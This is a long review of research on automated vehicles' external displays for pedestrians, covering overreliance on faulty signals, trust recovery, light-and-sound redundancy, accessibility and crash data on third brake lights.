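Pedestrians may benefit from the connection without seeing it. In an earlier system with spoken messages for people with impaired vision, a car announced "I'm stopping, you can cross" when it could confirm that the road was clear, and only "I'm stopping" when it couldn't. The follow-up proposes a similar rule for visual displays, which could show "cross with caution" when the car can't confirm that the other lanes are clear. This needs no new symbol and avoids combining an invitation with a prohibition. However, pedestrians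 would have to notice that part of the message was missing or had changed, and neither study tested this in traffic.

Linking can't remove every difference between vehicles either. Human-driven cars and older automated ones will carry no linked display for years, and *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk warning eHMI penetration rates* found that a row where only some vehicles signal can be harder to handle than one where all do. A linked car could use its sensors to include those vehicles in its message, as the Sydney design did when a human driver stopped, but the message would then depend on predicting what that driver will do next.

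### Many pedestrians and one signal

Adding pedestrians creates a different problem, because each has to work out whether a signal is meant for them. This is the most common concern in the review by Tran and colleagues. Of the 54 papers they reviewed, 30 discuss unclear recipients, 15 information overload and 14 safety across several lanes. Only 16 tested displays with several vehicles or several pedestrians, so much of this discussion is not yet based on evidence.

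People can doubt that a signal is for them even when nobody else is there. In one study of light signals in a shared space, most participants noticed the signal but did not assume it was addressed to them, although the scene had only one pedestrian. In another study, an automated car encountered a pedestrian and a human driver at the same time. When it gave one of them the right of way, most participants in the other role felt that it was wrongly addressing them.

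The remedies for the two problems conflict. Linked displays reduce several messages to one for the whole road, which suits a single pedestrian facing many cars. But a crowd may need different messages for different people, since a person at the kerb and a person halfway across face different risks. Tailoring messages to individuals usually means adding signals, and everyone else then has to look at each extra signal and rule it out.

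A projected line showing where a car will stop avoids some of this conflict, because everyone sees the same line and can judge whether the car will stop before reaching them. The white lines in Wilbrink and Oehl's experiment also marked the stopping point, but only people wearing the glasses would see them. Vehicles ahead can also block the view of a display mounted on the car. In a simulation that Tran and colleagues cite, a front display was therefore the best choice only when its car was first in the lane.

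Other designs move the signal from the car to the street. "Smart Curbs" detect approaching cars and light up the kerb based on where the pedestrian is standing, so pedestrians have one place to look however many cars are coming. Their developers also tested crosswalks projected by individual cars, and found that people stood in the first lane for longer while waiting for the second to clear. However, a city would have to pay to install and maintain smart kerbs, and pedestrians would have no signal to rely on where there were none.

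Phones and augmented-reality glasses could give each person their own message, but only if that person has the device. They can also overload people. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) cites an experiment in which participants disliked seeing safe zones, walking routes and vehicle intentions all at once. A combined message may not replace the separate ones, either. In a wearable-display study that the linked-display researchers cite, pedestrians wanted both a clear signal to cross and a response from each vehicle. The Sydney design similarly kept a light band on every car while only one projected a crossing.

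Other people's behaviour can matter more than any of these signals. In a trial on public roads, most people crossing in a group did not try to check the traffic if somebody was already on the crosswalk. One person who misreads a display could therefore lead several others into the road. Computer-controlled pedestrians can imitate this behaviour only roughly. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) describes an experiment that puts two real participants, who are strangers, in the same virtual street. One stands closer to the approaching cars, and the other stands farther away and can see how the cars respond to the first. The experiment compares having no display with displays on the vehicle, in the street and on the pedestrian, to find out whether each participant can tell whom a message is for.

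## A display that contradicts what the car does

In the two-lane street, every display was correct about its own car, but pedestrians struggled because the displays in the two lanes conflicted. A single display that is easy to see and understand can cause a different problem, unrelated to overload. People may follow it without checking what the car is doing, which researchers call overreliance. Watching a light takes less effort than judging a car's speed, but relying on the light alone is safe only when it is correct.

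In most experiments, researchers count higher trust as a benefit of displays. In *eHMI for All*, for example, trust averaged 3.72 with displays and 2.97 without. But trust helps pedestrians only if the display is trustworthy. Even a correct signal can mislead. Ye and colleagues found some evidence that people thought "Walk" in one lane also applied to the other. A wrong signal tests more directly whether people still watch the car.

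### A light on a car that kept going

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, let people get used to a reliable display and then made it fail. Their 60 participants, aged 18 to 35, walked across a virtual single-lane road in a large simulator room at the University of Leeds. In each of 50 trials, a car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h. The trials consisted of four blocks of 12, with one failure after the third block and another after the fourth. In each block, the car behaved in three ways:

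- It yielded with its display on in six trials.
- It yielded with its display off in two trials.
- It drove on with its display off in four trials.

Each participant had seen the display light up correctly 18 times, not counting practice, before it first failed. The researchers had also told participants that a lit display meant the car was yielding. The display was a thick white band of pulsing light around the car, which the researchers had made brighter after some people in pilot tests missed an earlier version. The results therefore apply to a signal that is hard to overlook.

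The light normally came on one second before the car began to brake for half the participants, and one second after for the other half. In both failure trials, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached the pedestrian about 2.8 seconds later.

The researchers left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of non-yielding cars. The table shows how many of the other 53 were on the road when a non-yielding car passed.

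| Trials | Display | People on the road |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 non-yielding trials before the first failure | Off | 4 of 53 |
| First failure | On | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| Second failure | On | 5 of 53 (9%) |

The car drove past at the same speed in all these trials, so the light is the obvious explanation for the increase from four people in 12 trials to 19 in one. The car hit only some of the 19, those who had walked more than about a metre into the road. Some people followed the light at first and then stepped back, so the count may miss a few who were briefly misled.

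Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to make people more vulnerable to the first failure, but it made no difference. Ten of the 28 people used to the early light were on the road, as were nine of the 25 used to the late one. This is surprising, because people used to the late light could have noticed that something was wrong. Their car had normally been braking for a second and had slowed by 8 to 11 km/h when the light came on, but in the failure trial it had not slowed at all. The result suggests that few of them were checking whether the car had slowed.

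All five people who were on the road in the second failure were used to the late light. The researchers suggest that people with the early light had learned to wait and check for braking, and that the late light left too little time for this. But both groups stepped out significantly later after the first failure, so people with the late light had also become more careful. The difference in the second failure rests on five people and needs to be replicated.

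The simulator may have made people bolder than they would be on a street, since nobody could get hurt. The seven excluded participants sometimes walked straight into a car's path. The share of people misled on a real road could be much lower than 36%, but the experiment still shows that a clear light can lead people to step in front of a car that is not slowing down.

### A car that slows for something else

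A display can also mislead even when it works correctly. Cars brake for red lights and queues as well as for pedestrians, and someone at the kerb may not be able to tell why a car is slowing. *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) recreated this situation in virtual reality with 30 people.

Two cars were waiting at a red light 34 metres beyond the pedestrian. Two more approached at 48 km/h, and participants could cross between them. The first approaching car always drove past the pedestrian to join the queue. The second began braking when it was 40 metres away. In 24 of every 30 trials, it stopped three metres short of the pedestrian. In the other six, it braked more gently and also joined the queue.

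The speeds and braking rates in the paper show how similar the two approaches look at first:

| Time since braking began | Car stopping for the pedestrian | Car slowing for the red light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 48 km/h, 40 m away | 48 km/h, 40 m away |
| 1 s | 40 km/h, 28 m away | 43 km/h, 27 m away |
| 2 s | 31 km/h, 18 m away | 37 km/h, 16 m away |
| 3 s | 22 km/h, 11 m away | 32 km/h, 7 m away |
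| 3.8 s | 15 km/h, 7 m away | 27 km/h, passing the pedestrian |

After one second, the cars' speeds differ by only 3 km/h and their positions by less than a metre. The difference is much clearer after three seconds, but by then the car that isn't stopping is less than a second away.

Each participant completed 30 trials with no signal, 30 with a new cyan light band that pulsed slowly around the windscreen, and 30 with headlights that flashed three times. British drivers often flash their headlights to give way, although the country's official driving rules do not accept this use. The researchers did not explain either signal. Both came on whenever the second car began to brake, whatever the reason, so they always accompanied braking, but anyone who took them to mean "I am giving way" would have been wrong one time in five.

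Lee and colleagues excluded one person, whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which it was heading for the queue. The results for the other 29 were:

| Measure | No signal | Light band | Headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed while the car was 6–39 m away and stopping for them | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Crossed while the car was 6–39 m away and slowing for the red light | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Crossed at any distance, car slowing for the red light | 57% | 54% | 57% |
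| Average start after the gap opened, car slowing for the red light | 0.07 s | 0.07 s | 0.18 s |
| Collisions in 174 trials, car slowing for the red light | 2 | 1 | 11 |

The first two rows cover the distances at which people had to interpret the braking. In 41% to 47% of trials, people crossed while the car was still more than 39 metres away, whichever signal it had. When the car was stopping for them, most of the others waited until it had almost stopped.

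Between those distances, people crossed about twice as often in front of a car that was stopping for them, so they could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart. The stopping car also took longer to cover that stretch, about 3.9 seconds rather than 3.0, but the difference is too small to explain a doubling.

Flashing headlights encouraged people to cross at these distances whether or not the car was going to stop. The share who crossed in front of the car heading for the queue was 57% with or without the flashing, but with it people started a tenth of a second later on average. That car arrived 3.8 seconds after the gap opened, so the safe choices were to go immediately or stay put. The delay would hardly matter if everyone shared it, but the average may include a few people who hesitated, saw the flash and then walked out.

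All 14 collisions involved the same five people, so the collision rates are uncertain even though the difference between the signals was statistically significant. The comparison also can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of visibility, because flashing headlights can be seen from farther away than the light band.

*Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment by much of the same team, also found that people respond slowly to an unexplained new signal. Twenty people met cars with flashing headlights and another 20 met cars with the light band, in 144 trials each. Flashing headlights brought crossings forward by about a second. The light band brought them forward by only about 0.2 seconds, and only after people had seen it at least 12 times. A signal that people don't understand seems to have little effect, good or bad. Kaleefathullah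 and colleagues also used a new light band, but they had explained it, and a third of their participants followed it into the path of a moving car.

A display that says only that the car is braking may not solve the problem. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2025) reports a video experiment that compared two displays, one meaning "I am braking" and the other "I intend to yield to you". Participants repeatedly took the braking message to mean that the car would yield. They rated the user experience of the two displays about equally. Both displays also helped when they stayed dark, because this drew attention to a car that was failing to yield.

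### Signals help most when people can't check them

Displays add the most when a car's movement is hard to interpret. In a test-track experiment by Dey and colleagues, described in the 2022 Leeds paper, a display affected people's willingness to cross when the car braked early or gently, but not when it braked hard or kept its speed. The headlights in the 2024 experiment also had their effect while the car was still some way off and its braking was ambiguous.

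A wrong signal does most harm where a correct one helps most, when pedestrians can't tell from the car's movement whether it is stopping. People who can see whether it is stopping have little need for a light and are unlikely to be fooled by a wrong one. In the Duke field test, only 12% of people used the display to decide whether to cross, so a wrong message would probably have misled few of them.

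Pedestrians could protect themselves by waiting for the car to slow before trusting its display, but they would lose much of the display's benefit. In the trials by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, a yielding car slowed by only 8 to 11 km/h in its first second of braking, and people are poor at noticing such changes from a distance. Checking would therefore take at least a second, which is roughly the time a display saves.

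When the car was stopping for them, people waited until it had almost come to a halt in 35% of trials with no signal and 25% with flashing headlights. The headlights therefore led about 10 more people to cross sooner for every 100 correct signals, but there were about five more collisions for every 100 wrong signals. With four correct signals for each wrong one, as in the experiment, that is roughly one extra collision for every eight people who crossed sooner. These figures come from a virtual street and very few collisions, so they can't predict injuries on real roads, but they show that a display would have to be wrong far less than a fifth of the time to be worth having.

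Making failures rarer reduces dangerous encounters, but it also gives people fewer reasons to stay alert. They may soon stop checking. Nine of the 11 collisions with flashing headlights happened the first or second time in a block that the car was heading for the queue. The first time came after only four trials in which the car had stopped for the pedestrian.

With more experience, people waited longer before crossing in front of a yielding car with flashing headlights, apparently because they had learned to look for braking. Lee and colleagues compare this with a 2023 study of drivers in Malaysia, where turn indicators are less reliable than in Britain. Malaysian drivers paid more attention to how other cars moved, while British drivers relied heavily on the indicators. Pedestrians who rarely see a display fail may come to rely on it in the same way, which would usually work but leave them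 poorly prepared for a failure.

### Teaching people what a signal means

Instruction can make an unclear message easier to understand. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, tested this in a Japanese car park with 32 people aged 23 to 68. A hidden driver drove a car at about 4 km/h and stopped for each participant. A display then showed a Japanese phrase meaning that the car was not moving. The researchers deliberately chose a vague phrase, which could also suggest that the car had broken down.

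After five encounters with the display, participants read an explanation of it, watched a demonstration and met the car five more times. They then found the car's intentions easier to understand and its behaviour easier to predict, and they felt less danger and more relief. Their trust and hesitation did not change significantly. They walked about 5% more slowly, and for most of the crossing their speeds varied less. Liu and Hirayama suggest that people felt no need to hurry for a car with nobody in it.

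The experiment shows that instruction can correct a misunderstanding, although some of the improvement could come from practice because everyone experienced the conditions in the same order. More importantly, the car always stopped and the display was always right, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a wrong signal.

Instruction may even increase overreliance. Kaleefathullah and colleagues told participants that a lit display meant the car was yielding and gave no hint that the display might be wrong. They recommend also teaching pedestrians about a display's limits, for instance that it may be meant for another pedestrian or for a crossing farther down the road. That seems sensible, but pedestrians would have to remember a general warning in the few seconds when a bright light signals that they can cross. None of these experiments compared people who had received such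 a warning with people who had not.

### How quickly trust returns

In the first failure at Leeds, trust in the car fell to around 2 on a 1-to-10 scale, and perceived risk rose to around 8. Trust recovered quickly in later trials. People used to the early light still trusted the car less than before the failure, but for those used to the late light, the remaining drop was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

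Trust recovered even faster in an earlier virtual reality experiment. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, showed nine people one wrong display in the ninth of 12 trials. The car either showed a green walking figure and did not stop, or showed a yellow hand and stopped. Trust fell sharply but had recovered by the next trial. Seven of the nine said afterwards that the car had behaved as they expected, so some may have recovered quickly because the failure made little impression on them.

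All nine people waited during the failure, including those facing a stopped car that showed a yellow hand. A wrong signal can therefore also make people miss a safe chance to cross. Their caution is consistent with the Leeds result, because at most five of them saw the green figure on a car that kept going. If each of those five had a 36% chance of walking out, all five would wait about 11% of the time.

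Repeated failures can do more damage to trust. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people videos of a car in a parking area after explaining its light signals. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after 18 trials with a correct display, then fell below its starting level, to 4.04, after another 18 trials in which six displays were wrong. The researchers measured trust straight after those trials, so it might have recovered with further correct signals.

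In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, people's crossing decisions soon returned to normal after a car failed to yield, but their trust took longer to recover. Researchers who measured only trust might wrongly conclude that people were still crossing more cautiously.

Age may matter too. Hensch and colleagues found that participants aged 65 and over trusted the display more than younger adults did (5.17 versus 4.29), and the failures lowered their ratings of its usefulness by a smaller amount. Older pedestrians are more likely to be badly hurt if a car hits them, yet Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested nobody over 35, and the oldest participant in the headlight experiment was 36.

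## One message in two forms: light with sound, symbol with text

Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants stepped in front of a moving car because they saw its signal and believed it. Pedestrians can also miss a correct signal, for instance if they are watching another lane, have poor eyesight or are standing beside a building site. Designers try to prevent this with redundancy, such as adding a bell to a light or a word to a symbol. Two well-known psychological findings about repeated messages seem to contradict each other.

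When people are asked to press a button as soon as they notice a light or a tone, they respond faster on average if both come together than if either comes alone. Psychologists call this the redundant signals effect. But repetition can hinder learning. In the early 1990s, Paul Chandler and John Sweller found that people learned better from a self-explanatory diagram alone than from the same diagram with text that repeated its content, a result known as the redundancy effect.

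In a detection task, people already know what each signal means and need only one of them, so they can ignore whichever comes second. In a learning task, people have to read a paragraph and match it to the diagram before they can tell that it repeats the diagram, which uses up working memory. Detection experiments also measure response time, while learning experiments test what people understood.

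A pedestrian crossing a road may need both to notice a display and to work out what it means. Someone who has met the display many times only has to notice it, but a newcomer also has to interpret it, and a long second message could get in the way. A second form can also add information rather than repeat it, as when a word appears beside a symbol that a pedestrian can't interpret.

### A race between two signals

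The simplest explanation of the redundant signals effect is a race, in which a person responds to whichever signal they notice first. Suppose someone is equally likely to notice a light after one second or two, and the same is true of a sound. Each signal alone takes 1.5 seconds to notice on average. If the two times are independent, both signals take two seconds only a quarter of the time, so the average with both falls to 1.25 seconds, even though neither signal has become easier to notice.

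The chance that a person has noticed at least one signal by time *t* is

P(light or sound by *t*) = P(light by *t*) + P(sound by *t*) − P(light and sound by *t*)

The last term can't be negative, which gives the race model inequality:

P(response to both signals by *t*) ≤ P(response to light by *t*) + P(response to sound by *t*)

The psychologist Jeff Miller used this inequality in 1982 to test whether a race is a sufficient explanation. If 20% of responses to a light and 15% of responses to a tone come within 0.3 seconds, a race allows at most 35% within that time when both signals are present. A figure of 45% would mean the brain was combining the signals before responding. The test assumes that neither signal slows the processing of the other.

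For a designer, the overlap between misses matters more than the upper limit. Suppose a pedestrian notices a car's light in time on 60% of occasions and its sound on 50%:

| When people miss the signals | Notice at least one in time |
|---|---|
| They hear the sound only when they also see the light | 60% |
| The misses are independent | 80% |
| They never miss both | 100% |

If misses are independent, the chance of missing both signals is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so 80% of pedestrians notice at least one. The inequality sets no useful limit here, because 60% and 50% add up to more than 100%. Misses coincide when one cause blocks both signals, as when someone wearing headphones is reading a phone. They rarely coincide when the cause affects only one sense, as glare or the noise of a drill does.

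Two signals can also distract from each other. If people then notice the light only 40% of the time and the sound 30%, and noticing one is independent of noticing the other, they will notice at least one 58% of the time, slightly less often than they would notice the light if it were shown without the sound.

Redundancy of this kind protects against a missed message but not against a wrong one. If a car's software wrongly signals that the car is yielding, the light and the bell will both be wrong, and their agreement may make the mistake more convincing.

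### Little to gain in a quiet room

Dey, Senan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal eHMIs*, tested a light band that pulsed while a car was yielding, a bell that rang while it was yielding, and a droning sound whose pitch fell as it slowed. The 29 participants watched videos of a car approaching on an empty road with every combination of the three signals, including none, and used a slider to show how willing they were to cross.

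When the car yielded, people were more willing to cross with any of the seven combinations than with no signal, but the seven did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers had expected extra signals to help, because Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that people can process sights and sounds at the same time.

The conditions left little room for improvement. The laboratory was silent, there was only one car to watch, and the researchers explained every signal beforehand. If people notice a light 95% of the time, a second signal can add at most five percentage points. Seven participants still had trouble with the light, mostly with seeing whether it was blinking, so sound could have helped them. But a small average gain could easily go undetected with 29 participants.

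The interviews fit the idea of a race between signals. Fifteen people said they had concentrated on one signal and ignored the others. One had "focused on the first one that I was completely certain about". Others could not ignore the extra signals, and 14 found all three together unpleasant, with several complaining of too much information. Dey and colleagues suggest that the redundancy effect could explain this, since matching up repeated messages takes working memory. Although the combinations made some people uncomfortable, they did not make people significantly less willing to cross. Most people liked the light with one sound, though they disagreed about which sound.

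Added sounds can also be hard to interpret correctly. Eight participants weren't sure whether the drone's falling pitch meant the car was yielding or came from the Doppler effect, the change in pitch that a moving source produces. The bell was simpler because it was either ringing or silent, although it reminded some people of a warning or a level crossing.

In some videos, the car slowed from 50 to 20 km/h and then drove on without stopping. With no signal, people became more willing to cross as the car slowed, then abruptly changed their minds. In these videos, only the combination of all three signals differed significantly from no signal. It did not differ significantly from the simpler combinations, so the result is weak evidence that people needed all three.

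### Getting the attention of someone in danger

Ahn, Lim and Kim (2021), in *Comparative Study on Differences in User Reaction by Visual and Auditory Signals*, found that people understood the information best when light was combined with sound. The study tested 18 people, using a Wizard of Oz set-up, in situations where a vehicle was close to a pedestrian. In most cases, sound had the advantage in cognitive responses, and participants also rated it more highly as a warning.

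Ahn and Lim (2022), two of the same researchers, followed this up with 36 students in South Korea in *Comparison and Evaluation of Visual and Auditory Signals*. They filmed a night-time scene in which a parked automated vehicle blocked the view between a pedestrian and an approaching driver. The parked vehicle warned the pedestrian with a light band, a beep, the written word "stop", the spoken word "stop", or one visual signal combined with one sound. Participants watched pairs of these warnings in a headset and chose the one they thought would better prevent an accident.

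Each participant made seven choices. Each warning therefore came up 63 times, and the paper's counts give these shares:

| Warning | Share of comparisons in which people chose it |
|---|---|
| Spoken "stop" | 16% |
| Light band | 24% |
| Beep | 30% |
| Written "stop" | 32% |
| Light band and spoken "stop" | 67% |
| Light band and beep | 71% |
| Written and spoken "stop" | 71% |
| Written "stop" and beep | 89% |

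Every combination did much better than any single signal. The paper's text describes the light band with speech as the best design, but the written word with a beep did clearly better in the paper's own counts. It also scored highest for intuitiveness and as a warning.

Ahn and Lim conclude that either sight or hearing should carry the main message and the other should support it. A beep attracts attention, and the written word gives the instruction. Writing and speaking the same word is closer to pure repetition, and people liked it less. Their statistical model predicts that people would choose text with a beep over text with speech about 76% of the time.

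That preference is weak evidence of a redundancy effect, though, because people disliked the voice even by itself. In seven comments people called it scary or unpleasant, and in five they called it too soft to sound urgent. A firmer voice might have made the preference much smaller. The experiment also measured opinions about accident prevention, not whether anyone stopped sooner.

Lyu and colleagues report that Bindschädel and colleagues (2023), in a Wizard of Oz experiment, found that a sound helped pedestrians as much as a visual display. This shows that one sense can replace the other, but not whether using both is better than using one. It is consistent with Dey and colleagues' finding that people did about equally well with a light or a sound.

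Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the studies' tasks and measures. Dey and colleagues asked people who were already watching a car how willing they were to cross, so a second signal could add little. In the South Korean studies, a vehicle had to warn someone of danger, and the researchers also asked which warnings people understood best or preferred. The participants in the silent laboratory also liked a light with one sound, even though it had no measurable effect on their willingness to cross.

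### What happens in a noisy street

Noise also matters, because a sound can't help people who don't hear it. In *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) tested 25 hearing people and 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing people who used hearing aids or implants. In virtual reality, participants walked on a treadmill to cross in front of a yielding car. The car always showed a pulsing light strip and the word "STOPPING", then "STOPPED". In some trials, it also rang a bell or played a voice saying "I'm stopping", then "I'm stopped".

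The background was either a fairly quiet street, averaging 58 decibels, or a market with a construction site, averaging 70. The added sounds averaged 65 decibels at two metres. Outdoors, a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the same sounds would be about 51 decibels at ten metres. People can sometimes pick out a distinctive sound that is quieter than the surrounding noise, but the margin here was small.

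After each condition, participants rated their mental workload on a 21-point scale, where lower scores are better. The averages for both groups combined show how noise affected the benefit. The figure for no added sound in the loud street was calculated from the paper's other averages.

| Background | No added sound | Bell | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Loud | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

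Speech significantly reduced workload in the quiet street, but in the loud street average workload was about the same with speech as with no added sound. People may have had to strain to make out the words. In both streets, the bell and speech also increased trust and made the car seem more useful, mainly among hearing participants.

In 432 crossings, the sounds had no significant effect on where people looked or when they stepped out. One reason may be their timing. The visual display came on as soon as the car began to yield, but the sound started 1.5 seconds later so that the car would be closer. The sound could therefore prompt an earlier decision only if the person hadn't already noticed the light or the braking. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with a road experiment in which people decided faster when a vehicle played a sound to convey its intention.

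Even the car without an added sound had tyre noise and an artificial hum like those European rules require of quiet vehicles, and 20 of the 36 participants said they heard these sounds clearly. The experiment therefore measured the value of adding a bell or a voice to a display, a movement cue and existing sound.

### When one sense is missing

An average can hide the main benefit of redundancy. If 98% of people in a town can see a light and 2% can't, adding a sound that everyone can hear raises the share who receive the message by only two percentage points, which a typical experiment would not detect. But without the sound, that 2% would get no signal. Dey and colleagues recruited only people with normal or corrected vision, so their study could not measure this benefit.

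Xu and colleagues describe a workshop in which Colley and other researchers found that blind and partially sighted participants preferred speech to other sounds. A follow-up study in virtual reality compared the short message "Cross" with "I'm stopping, you can cross". The longer message seemed to reduce mental load.

This doesn't contradict the redundancy effect, because "I'm stopping" is new information for someone who can't see the car slow down. The extra words explain why it is safe to cross. The same message could be redundant for a sighted person at the same kerb, so designers can't judge redundancy from the message alone.

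The longer message tells people that they can cross, which design guidance discourages. People with hearing loss may also catch only part of it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, one participant heard just "Stop" from "I'm stopped", which could sound like an order to the pedestrian. Longer messages may still be more useful to people who can't see, even though they contain more words to miss.

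The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants also varied in which sounds they could hear. In the loud street, six of the 11 heard the bell and five heard the speech well enough to count. Only two heard both, so nine heard at least one, compared with 8.3 expected if hearing the bell and hearing the speech were independent. Slightly fewer participants therefore missed both sounds than chance would predict, but 11 people are too few to show a pattern.

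Participants heard the bell and the voice in separate trials, so the results don't show that a car should play both together. A bell ringing over a voice could make the words harder to understand. The type of hearing loss and the hearing device also matter. Three participants' hearing aids filtered out the bell as background noise, and two people suggested a deeper voice because hearing loss often affects high pitches.

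Neither sound significantly improved the ratings given by the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. Seven of these 11 people ranked the car without an added sound above at least one of the other versions, compared with one of the 25 hearing participants. Age could explain part of this difference, because the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants averaged 54 years old and the hearing participants 26. One man heard neither sound even in the quiet street, but said he could cross using the light and text alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that future designs could also use touch.

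Redundant displays may help other groups too. Xu and colleagues cite an online video study by Haimerl and colleagues in which people with intellectual disabilities responded positively to displays that engaged more than one sense. This result is encouraging, although the participants were judging videos, which is much easier than crossing a street.

### Symbols, text and a projected crossing for older people

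Designers can also repeat a message within one sense. Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022) tested this in virtual reality with 20 younger adults (average age 25) and 20 older adults (average age 67). Their paper, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, is separate from the experiment on "self-driving" signs, which has the same main title. The car's grille showed a red pedestrian while the car was driving, a black hand on an amber square while it was braking, and a green pedestrian with the French for "Please cross" once it had stopped. The car also projected onto the road a flashing amber crossing that turned green when the car stopped.

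Participants watched the car yield in eight ways and rated the safety of each from 0 to 100, but did not cross. Without the display, older people rated emergency braking that ended five metres away at 67 on average, while younger people rated it at 51. When the older participants sat inside the car and felt the braking, their average rating was 36 points lower than from the kerb. This suggests that they had trouble seeing how abrupt the braking was.

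With the display, the two age groups no longer differed significantly in how they rated that manoeuvre from the kerb. For emergency braking that ended two metres away, the gap between their ratings shrank from 15 points to 10. Bellet and colleagues conclude that the display helped older people judge braking more accurately. But the gap could also have shrunk because younger people felt safer, and the display did not show how hard the car was braking.

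The effect on acceptance was larger. Older pedestrians' acceptance of automated vehicles rose from 56 without the display to 93 with it, close to the level among younger people. The trials without the display always came first, so familiarity with the task and the virtual street may have contributed to the increase.

The experiment also can't show that repetition caused any of these gains, because everyone saw the symbols, text and projection together. A symbol alone might have done as well. Researchers would need to test each part separately and then in pairs, with older people making real crossing decisions. The amber hand is sensible either way, since it means that the car intends to yield but that people should wait until it has stopped.

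### When several cars sound at once

Pedestrians can see which car a light belongs to, but they may not be able to tell which car a sound comes from. Participants in the study by Dey and colleagues noticed this problem even though they met only one car at a time, and one asked how they would know which car a bell came from on a busy street. If one lane is stopping and the other isn't, a pedestrian who hears "I'm stopping" has to work out which car the voice came from, and someone who can't see the cars has to do this by ear. Xu and colleagues report that hearing aids don't reliably help people locate sounds and can make it harder.

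The sounds would also interfere with one another. If a pedestrian is trying to hear one of four equally loud cars at the same distance, the other three together are almost 5 decibels louder. Making every car louder would not change that difference.

The timing of the sounds makes this worse, because messages from two cars would probably overlap. Once stopped, the car in the experiment by Xu and colleagues played "I'm stopped" for 0.7 seconds, paused for 1.1 seconds and repeated the message. If two such cars stopped at random moments, their messages would have a 78% chance of overlapping (1.4 ÷ 1.8), and they would then overlap on every repetition. The bell lasted 1.1 seconds with a one-second pause, so two bells would always overlap.

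Linked cars could take turns signalling, or one could signal for all of them. Sending the message to a pedestrian's phone as speech or vibration would spare everyone else the sound.

People who live nearby would hear these signals all day. Xu and colleagues note that more than 20% of Europeans are already exposed to harmful levels of transport noise. A car could make a sound only when it is yielding to someone, as theirs did, but on a busy street residents could still hear a bell or a voice every few seconds.

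## The third brake light

No display for pedestrians has yet been used on millions of cars for years, so crash records can't show whether one prevents collisions. They can show this for an older added signal, the third brake light, a red lamp in the middle of a car's rear that usually sits higher than the other two. Its history shows how much the effect of an added signal can change between a trial and everyday use, though not how pedestrians would respond to a display, since the light is meant for the drivers behind.

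### What the lamp repeats and what it adds

The lamp comes on with the two lower brake lights and means the same thing. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998), an evaluation for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives several reasons why the repetition might still help. The lamp is close to where following drivers usually look. It signals only braking, so drivers are less likely to mistake it for a tail lamp or turn signal. It can also add information, because drivers can sometimes see it through the windows of the car in front and learn that the car beyond is braking.

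A laboratory study, *Rear light arrangements for cars equipped with a center high-mounted stop lamp*, supports placing the centre lamp apart from the other lights. People did a tracking task and pressed a brake pedal when they saw brake lights. They performed better when the centre lamp was well above the other lights than when it was next to them.

*Effect of the Center High-Mounted Stop Lamp on Vans and Trucks* reports 1,087 trials in ordinary traffic, with drivers who didn't know they were being timed. They braked only 0.09 seconds sooner when the vehicle ahead had the lamp. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.25 metres in that time.

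### From fleet trials to the road

The first large trial began in 1975 with 2,100 taxis in the Washington area (*Rear Guard*, TR News, 1989). Some had the centre lamp, some had other new arrangements of lights, and the rest kept their original lights. The next trial covered 55 million miles with 5,400 telephone-company cars, half of them fitted with the lamp (*Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp*, 1981). Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick tested the lamp on New York taxis (*A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems*, 1981).

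In all three trials, the lamp roughly halved "relevant" rear impacts, those in which the car in front was braking. These make up about two-thirds of all rear impacts, so Kahane and Hertz restate the results as reductions of 34% to 36% in all rear impacts.

The United States then required the lamp on new cars from the 1986 model year, and NHTSA predicted a 33% reduction. Its first estimate from road data, for the summer of 1986, was 15%. *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data* (Kahane, 1989) found a 17% reduction in relevant impacts across 11 states, equivalent to 11.3% of all rear impacts.

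Kahane and Hertz followed the effect for ten years using police records from eight states, where cars had about 300,000 rear impacts a year. The records did not show how far each car had travelled, so they compared rear impacts with other crashes, which the lamp should not affect. Florida's figures for 1987 show the method:

| Model year | Rear impacts | Other crashes | Rear impacts per other crash |
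|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, mostly without the lamp | 6,773 | 22,959 | 0.295 |
| 1986, with the lamp | 7,161 | 25,989 | 0.276 |

The ratio is about 7% lower for cars with the lamp. But rear impacts make up a smaller share of crashes as cars age, perhaps because older cars pass to more aggressive drivers or to areas with less traffic. Comparing 1986 cars with 1980 cars in the same records would therefore make the lamp appear to increase rear impacts by 20%. Kahane and Hertz estimated the effect of age in each state and removed it. To check this correction, they applied the same method to neighbouring model years that either both had the lamp or both lacked it. The average difference was only about 0.2%, so the correction did not produce the lamp's apparent benefit.

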